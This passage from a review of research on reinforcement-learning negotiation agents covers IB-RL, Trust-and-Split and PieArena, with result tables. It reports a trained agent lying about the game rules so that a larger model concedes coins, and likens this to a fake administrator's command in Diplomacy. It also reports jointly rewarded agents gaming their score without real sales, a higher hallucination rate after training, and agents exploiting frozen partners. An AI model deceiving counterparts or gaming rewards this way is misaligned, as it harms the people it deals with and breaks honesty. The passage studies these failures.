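The tests used GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models as opponents, and again no people. The 4-billion-parameter model's average win rate in the negotiation game was 1% before training, 17% with SPIRAL's method and 32% with the new one. An 8-billion-parameter model also reached 17% and 32% with the two methods. Agents trained with the new method therefore still failed to win about two-thirds of their games. The new method also rewards a result for being rare, whether or not a person would find the play behind it sensible.

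### Two models that learn separately

When one model plays both sides, a change to the seller also changes the buyer. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead trained two separate models together. Each had its own reward and learned only from its own words. To keep the training stable, they updated the two models at different speeds and sometimes had one play against an older version of the other.

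They used this method for Deal or No Deal, where each model earned its own points. For comparison, they trained other agents against a frozen partner, either the untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model or DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table gives agreement rates for the 9-billion-parameter agents. None of them had trained against GLM-5.2, another large language model.

| Agent's partner in training | With that partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
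|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Learning partner (first agent) | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Learning partner (second agent) | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The agent that practised with a frozen Qwen did much worse with DeepSeek, as one would expect if it had learned to exploit Qwen. The agent that practised with DeepSeek had no such trouble with GLM-5.2, and reached agreement with GLM-5.2 slightly more often than with DeepSeek. Choosing a stronger frozen partner thus removed much of the problem.

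Training with a partner that was also learning helped further. The two agents that learned together averaged about 5.6 and 6.3 points out of 10 with GLM-5.2, with failed negotiations counted as zero, while the agent that practised with DeepSeek averaged 5.2. The pair's extra agreements therefore didn't come from conceding everything.

Wang, Cai and colleagues treat the low agreement rates between copies as a sign of overfitting to the training partner. Their own agents show a milder form of this, with agreement falling from 97% with their training partner to about 71% with a copy. But two hard bargainers can also deadlock for reasons unrelated to overfitting, as the copies in Chawla and colleagues' study did, so the results with unfamiliar models are better evidence about overfitting.

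The second task was selling cars by telephone, where the agent had to get a customer's permission to make contact on the messaging service WeChat. The agent first learned to imitate real calls, then practised with a customer model that was also learning. In the tests, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, and the agent called each one three times. It got permission at least once from 89.6% of them, compared with 84.6% for the best agent trained with a customer model that did not learn.

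Practising with several frozen partners didn't help here, though Chawla and colleagues had hoped the variety would. An agent that trained with three different large models succeeded with only 64.2% of customers, barely more than the 62.8% before reward training. The researchers suspect that lessons from the different partners interfered with each other.

Giving the salesperson and the customer separate rewards mattered even more. When they shared one reward, they developed habits that raised their joint score without producing real sales, and success in the tests fell to 38.0%. In the normal set-up, the customer model earned its reward by behaving realistically, so it had no incentive to help the salesperson.

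The successful agent also became less accurate. GPT-5.5 checked the agent's claims against the customer's record and put its hallucination rate at 8.5%, up from 2.5% before reward training. People took part in the tests only by reading transcripts. Two annotators read 200 of the calls and judged whether the customer had really agreed, and each matched the recorded result 92% of the time.

### When two selfish learners share the gains

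The agents in *IB-RL* pursued only their own points in Deal or No Deal, but greed was risky because players who couldn't agree scored zero. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studied games without that penalty. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their demands.

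If both players always demand all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. The winning hand changes from round to round, so each player averages 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets 100, and each player averages 50. Both do better by taking turns, but in any single round the player with the losing hand gains by being greedy.

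Ordinary joint self-play produced greedy players in every model family the researchers tried, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In Trust-and-Split, the players told each other their hands truthfully but still demanded all the coins.

Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a frozen partner, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to use little reasoning. The Qwen model's reward rose as its partner's fell. It sometimes misstated the rules, claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The larger model accepted this, though a person who knows the game wouldn't. The trick resembles the fake administrator's command in Diplomacy.

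To encourage cooperation, the researchers used a method called Advantage Alignment. Let a_t be how much better than average the agent's action in round t turned out for the agent, and b_t the same quantity for its partner. The action's credit is

a_t + βγ × b_t × (γa_{t−1} + γ²a_{t−2} + …).

The number γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the bracket is positive, and actions that help the partner earn extra credit. If they have gone badly, the bracket is negative, and actions that hurt the partner earn the extra credit. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and retaliate against bad. It needs access to its partner's rewards only during training.

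The table shows what each type of agent averaged with each type of partner in Trust-and-Split. The selfish agents were trained with ordinary self-play, the generous ones to maximize the sum of both players' rewards, and the reciprocal ones with Advantage Alignment.

| Agent | With a selfish partner | With a generous partner | With a reciprocal partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
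| Generous | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocal | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The generous agents did very well together, but a selfish partner took most of the value from them. The reciprocal agents lost little to a selfish partner. They also discouraged selfishness, because an agent with a reciprocal partner earned 41.6 if it was reciprocal and 30.0 if it was selfish (last column). When the researchers froze the reciprocal agent and trained a new learner against it, the learner began to cooperate.

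The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs still ended with greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed output. The reciprocal agents also took somewhat more than their share from generous partners. These partners were all language models, so the study doesn't show whether people would recognise the retaliation as a response to their own behaviour and return to cooperating.

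### The missing test

None of these experiments had people negotiate with the trained agents, so the evidence is weaker in this respect than that of Lewis and colleagues in 2017, who had to test their agents with people to discover that the agents were losing deals.

In *PieArena* (2026), students on a negotiation course bargained with language-model agents through a web page. In one class exercise, students sold to the agent, and 92.1% of the 89 completed sessions ended in a deal. In a later assignment about hiring, the rate was 92.7% over 55 sessions. The class exercise compared two configurations of the agent, not a model before and after training on the value of its deals.

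A test of that kind wouldn't need to be large. When GPT-5.4 was the seller and a deal was possible, GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached a deal in 91% of negotiations, and the trained Qwen model did in 75%. If two buyers' deal rates with people differed by as much, 89 sessions with each buyer would give a gap of about three standard errors.
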